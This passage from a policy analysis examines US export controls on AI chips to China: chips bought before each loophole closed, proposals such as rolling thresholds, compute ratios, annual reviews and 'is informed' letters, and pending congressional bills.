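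The second reading fits the evidence best, though its supporters often overstate how self-reliant China has become. The controls have held back China's supply of chips much more clearly than the quality of its models. It is uncertain how much they sped up the growth of China's chip industry, because Beijing was already trying to build one.

### What China gained from the delays

ChinaTalk's figures, based on Epoch AI's data, show how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies bought before BIS closed each gap. The last column converts these counts by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed, assuming that the A800s were 80-gigabyte models.

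| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents by computing speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 74,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |
| Total | 1,733,000 | 378,000 | 1,976,000 |

These chips make up about 13% of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents by computing speed, or 21% of the capacity inside the country. Their combined memory bandwidth equals that of almost 2 million H100s. The H20s alone have about one and a half times the bandwidth of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The delay in restricting the H20 therefore helped Chinese inference much more than training.

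The A800s and H800s mattered more for training. Together they equal about 155,000 H100s, more than the 128,000 that Corvino roughly estimates all of China's dedicated training clusters need. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model underlying R1 on H800s.

These totals are an upper limit on the effect of the delays, because BIS could not have closed each gap on the first day and some buyers would have turned to smugglers or Huawei. Epoch AI notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power after H20 sales paused, so selling the H20 for longer may have slowed the move to Chinese chips.

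The delay in controlling memory may have done more harm. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million HBM stacks in the last four weeks before the controls, enough for about 875,000 910Cs, which would match the computing speed of 665,000 H100s. The actual number of 910Cs must be lower, because some stacks went to other companies or into faulty chips. Even half of the 875,000 would have close to the total computing speed of the A800s, H800s and H20s.

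Remote access is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's estimate, and BIS took more than three years to restrict it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs because of network delays, but some engineers avoided the delays by carrying their data to Malaysia in suitcases. BIS still has some control over rented chips, unlike the H20s already in China.

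## How could the rules be made to keep up?

No single reform would have closed all the gaps in the controls, because the gaps had different causes. BIS overlooked memory for more than a year. The H20's specifications, in contrast, were public almost at once, but the government still took 17 months to restrict the chip. The main proposals are limits that adjust to China's progress, fixed review dates, a team that looks for problems early, and more use of the powers BIS already has to act quickly.

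### A limit that follows China's own chips

In his August 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold". Each year, American intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make itself in commercial quantities. BIS would then allow sales of American chips that were at most marginally better than that chip.

BIS would compare the chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar wrote that BIS already used all four measures, although its published thresholds for finished AI chips included only TPP and performance density.

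He wanted Chinese developers to keep buying American hardware without gaining much from it. He objected to limits based on American technology, such as selling China only the fourth-best American chip, because that chip improves every year regardless of what Huawei can make.

The letter did not define "marginal". Moolenaar later introduced a bill, the SCALE Act, that would set the limit at 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale.

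### A fixed and a rolling limit over three years

To compare the two approaches, suppose that:

- The best American chip starts with a TPP of 56,000, like Nvidia's B300, and gets 1.6 times faster each year, in line with Nvidia's past record.
- The best Chinese chip starts at 8,000, about half an H100, and gets 1.4 times faster each year. This rate is a guess, since Huawei's newest chip is slower than the one before.
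- The fixed limit is 2,400, the practical limit for most single-die chips under the current rules.
- The rolling limit is 110% of the best Chinese chip, and BIS updates it every year without delay.

The permitted gap is the TPP of the best American chip divided by the limit. The last column shows the case where officials believe a claim that overstates the Chinese chip's speed by 50%.

| Year | Best US chip | Best Chinese chip | Rolling limit | Gap, fixed limit | Gap, rolling limit | Gap, rolling limit with inflated claim |
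|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56,000 | 8,000 | 8,800 | 23× | 6.4× | 4.2× |
| 1 | 89,600 | 11,200 | 12,300 | 37× | 7.3× | 4.8× |
| 2 | 143,400 | 15,700 | 17,200 | 60× | 8.3× | 5.5× |
| 3 | 229,400 | 22,000 | 24,100 | 96× | 9.5× | 6.3× |

Although the rolling limit was proposed by one of the main critics of H20 sales, it is much looser than the fixed limit from the start. It would let Chinese companies buy chips that are almost four times as fast as the H20, because Huawei's own chips are already far above the fixed limit.

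The gap under the rolling limit grows only because American chips are assumed to improve faster than Chinese ones. If Chinese chips also got 1.6 times faster each year, the gap would stay at 6.4. If they doubled in speed each year, it would shrink to 3.3 by the third year. A limit set at half the speed of the best American chip would keep the gap at two, but by the third year it would allow chips five times as fast as China's own.

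An inflated claim raises the rolling limit on speed proportionally. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would fall within that limit in year 2 if officials had accurate information, but in year 1 if they believed the inflated claim. BIS could correct the limit the following year, but it couldn't recall chips already exported.

The limit could be set too high without anyone lying. Huawei's 910C is about 50% faster than its newer 950, but many 910Cs contain processors made by TSMC. If officials counted the 910C as a Chinese chip, the starting limit would be about 13,200 instead of 8,800.

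"Commercial quantities" is harder still to establish. IFP estimated that a million H200-class chips would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies about 250,000. CNAS expected 390,000, and Epoch AI later put Huawei's output alone at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. Huawei has reason to exaggerate its production, and Nvidia would have reason to repeat Huawei's claims.

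The choice of measure matters at least as much as how often BIS updates it. In August 2025 the 910C had a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 GB/s, so a 110% limit would have excluded the H20, at 4,000 GB/s. Huawei's 950DT now matches the H20's bandwidth. If officials judged that China could make enough 950DTs, a rolling limit would allow the H20 on both speed and memory, even though Moolenaar had wanted to stop that chip.

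### A ceiling on total computing power

Moolenaar's second limit would apply to China's total computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes it as a ratio of at least 10 to 1 between American and Chinese computing power. If the ratio fell below that, the United States would stop selling chips to China.

The ceiling would adjust itself as American data centres grew, and it would limit purchases of many weak chips. But officials would have to decide what to count. Taking the 16 million H100-equivalents held by American cloud providers as the American total, and ChinaTalk's central estimates for China, gives these ratios:

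- **Chips bought legally or made in China:** 11.7 to 1, so sales could continue.
- **Smuggled chips as well:** 8.8 to 1, so sales would stop.
- **Rented chips as well:** 5.6 to 1.

Moolenaar defined China's total as its own production plus chips sold into China, which leaves it unclear whether smuggled chips count. On these figures, counting them or not would determine whether Nvidia could sell anything.

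AI Frontiers suggests a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1 and considers the government's 50% cap on H200-class sales too generous. Applying the same cap to more powerful chips would shrink the American lead further. But the estimates are too rough to distinguish 8 from 9, and too rough to determine when a multi-billion-dollar trade should stop and restart. Buyers would also rush to place orders whenever they expected sales to be halted.

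The SCALE Act leaves out the 10% ceiling. This makes the act easier to administer, since testing one chip is easier than counting all of them, but it drops the only part of Moolenaar's plan that limited quantity.

### Reviews on a fixed date

A simpler reform would require BIS to review its thresholds every year and publish its reasons for changing or keeping them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for limits on training, in which expert panels would meet regularly and regulators could revise limits quickly. A panel could adjust a limit when a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation.

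BIS could run the same published models on every chip sold in China and compare the speeds. The first test would have shown the H20's strength at inference.

The European Union's AI Act shows the weakness of letting regulators revise a threshold without requiring them to. The act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that regulators can change this number but have no formula for doing so, while the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, computation would grow fourfold even between annual reviews.

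An annual review in October 2024 could have restricted the H20 six months before the government's letter did. Going by its revenue, Nvidia sold perhaps 370,000 H20s in the last quarter before the letter. But buyers would have known the review date, and some would have ordered early. BIS could reduce early ordering by making changes effective on the day it published them. Even with an annual review, though, BIS might not change the rules.

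### A team that looks for the next bottleneck

In April 2025 IFP proposed a technical team to warn officials about changes in AI before companies exploited them. The team would study unreleased models and foreign chip designs, predict their effects on security, and advise on the numbers in export rules.

IFP wanted to put the team in the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST can pay technical staff more than most agencies can, and companies trust it. But it doesn't have a security mission, so the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council would have to give the team one. Companies might then trust NIST less and share less with it, because it would be helping to restrict their sales.

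The case of high-bandwidth memory is the best argument for such a team. After the 2022 rule, someone looking for the next bottleneck could have identified memory by listing the parts Huawei had to import. BIS could then have prepared a rule before Chinese companies began to stockpile.

An early warning would have helped less with the H20. IFP argues that engineers knew by about mid-2024 that inference chips would be crucial, but in most past delays officials spent far longer agreeing on a fix than noticing the problem. IFP also cites reports that rules covering the H20 might already have been ready in April 2025. If so, they were waiting for approval, which a warning team could do little to speed up.

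The team would also have to keep its work secret, or its warnings would set off the kind of stockpiling that followed the leak of the memory controls.

### Letters to single companies

BIS can already act within days by sending an "is informed" letter, as it did to stop sales of the H20. It can also send a "red flag" letter, which doesn't block a sale but tells the company about warning signs. The company must then investigate and can't later claim it didn't know.

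A letter gives buyers no time to stockpile. If BIS had sent one when Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, it could have blocked most of the 237,000 A800s and H800s that Chinese companies later bought, though some buyers would have found other sources.

But BIS has to write separately to every maker of a similar chip. Companies without a letter can't see the standard, and nobody can comment on it. The government can also withdraw a letter as quickly as it sent it, as it effectively did with the H20.

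Letters would work better as temporary measures. Each could expire after six months unless BIS had published a matching rule. Twenty months after the H20 letter, BIS still has not added that letter's limits on memory and links to its published thresholds.

### Broad rules with exemptions

BIS could require a licence for every data-centre AI chip and exempt the harmless ones, instead of listing the chips that need one. A company with a new design would then have to show that it qualified for an exemption. Any delay would keep the chip out of China, whereas a chip that falls below the current thresholds can go there until BIS changes them.

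CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the AI Diffusion Rule as an admission that the government could not police every data centre. The rule would have reduced the surplus of chips around the world, leaving fewer to leak to China. Companies in most countries could have bought more chips if they cut their supply ties with China and met strict standards.

The government abandoned that rule in May 2025 amid protests from the industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. This strongly suggests that a rule this broad can provoke enough opposition to fail before it is tested. Its main parts never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether it would have reduced smuggling.

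Exemptions also create new loopholes. A company might market a data-centre chip as a gaming card, or claim to be using its chips for product recommendations. And officials would have to process many more applications, most of them for harmless sales.

A narrower version seems more practical. BIS could require a licence for any new data-centre chip designed specifically for China, until officials have tested it. This would have covered the A800, H800 and H20 without affecting sales to Brazil or Malaysia.

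### Speed and stability

Changing the rules quickly prevents the kind of stockpiling that preceded the 2024 memory controls, but it is costly for companies that have complied. The H20 letter left Nvidia with stock it could not sell. Designing a chip takes years, so a limit that moves every year could make a product illegal to export before its first delivery. Exporters also have to reclassify their products after each change, which is easier for Nvidia than for a small server company.

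Haste also leads to mistakes, such as the accidental control on computer technology in the 2022 rule. Allies complain separately that a government planning a data centre around American chips needs to know it can still buy them when the building is ready.

Supporters of faster rulemaking can answer that restricting a chip by mistake is easier to undo than allowing its sale by mistake, because BIS can license the chip later but can't retrieve chips already sold. This is a good argument, though a lost market may not come back either, as Nvidia found when the government let it sell the H20 again.

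BIS can reduce the conflict by protecting goods already in transit instead of delaying a whole rule. The November 2026 rule took effect at once but gave qualifying shipments in transit 30 days to arrive, according to Morrison Foerster. A buyer can't use that period to place new orders.

The case for issuing rules quickly is strongest when a few companies make a product that buyers can stockpile, such as high-bandwidth memory. It is much weaker for rules that affect thousands of ordinary buyers in friendly countries, because BIS would learn more from public comments and stockpiling is less of a concern.

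### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon put some of the thresholds into law. As of 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chip-making equipment, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

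Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority access to advanced chips. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the act's main principles.

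Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH on 30 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale met certain conditions and notify Congress 30 days before approving it. The bill would also speed up trusted American companies' exports to allies.

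The House version, as introduced, went further. It would have cancelled existing licences, blocked new ones until the government produced a national security strategy, and let Congress veto sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Banks's office said his bill would write the H200 rule into law, which would have had nearly the opposite effect on the H200. The Business Times describes the measure as a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which suggests that H200 sales could continue.

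Both versions include BIS's current thresholds and add limits on memory bandwidth and link speed. The new limits match those the government reportedly sent Intel in a 2025 letter, so they would cover the H20.

A law is harder to update than a regulation. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* explains that under the House version, a committee of officials could change the numbers by majority vote, but not until 18 months after the government submitted its strategy. Banks's version sets the wait at 24 months. Both waits are longer than the gaps between the Biden administration's main rules.

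The delay would probably affect loosening the rules more than tightening them. The House version also covers any chip on BIS's control list, so BIS could still add products to that list. But the text published by Congress fixes the definitions of TPP and performance density as they stood on 15 December 2025. BIS had to rewrite its first measure of speed within a year. If engineers found a flaw in these definitions, Congress might have to pass another law to correct it.

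### Disagreement about the aim

Faster procedures help only if officials agree on what they want. Tang and Tran argue that the government has never settled whether the controls should cap China's AI capability, slow its progress, or merely influence how it develops.

Suppose Huawei doubles the speed of its best chip. An official who wants to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia would raise the US export limit so that Nvidia could compete, while one who wants to cap China's capability would leave the limit alone or lower it. Even if both had the same facts on the same day, they could still need months to agree.

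Moolenaar's letter contains this conflict too. He wanted to preserve China's dependence on American hardware, protect American chip companies and limit China's AI. A rolling threshold is a compromise between these aims, and officials would have to renegotiate it whenever they decided how much better American chips sold to China could be than Huawei's.

Policy remained inconsistent in 2025. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, but that same month the government promised Nvidia licences to export the H20. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, wrote that policy on advanced chips "has become less clear".

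A fixed review date could at least force officials to put their reasons on record. If BIS had been required to explain in October 2024 why the H20 was still on sale, it would have had to say whether it considered the chip harmless or wanted to protect Nvidia's sales. Critics could then have challenged that reason instead of guessing at it.
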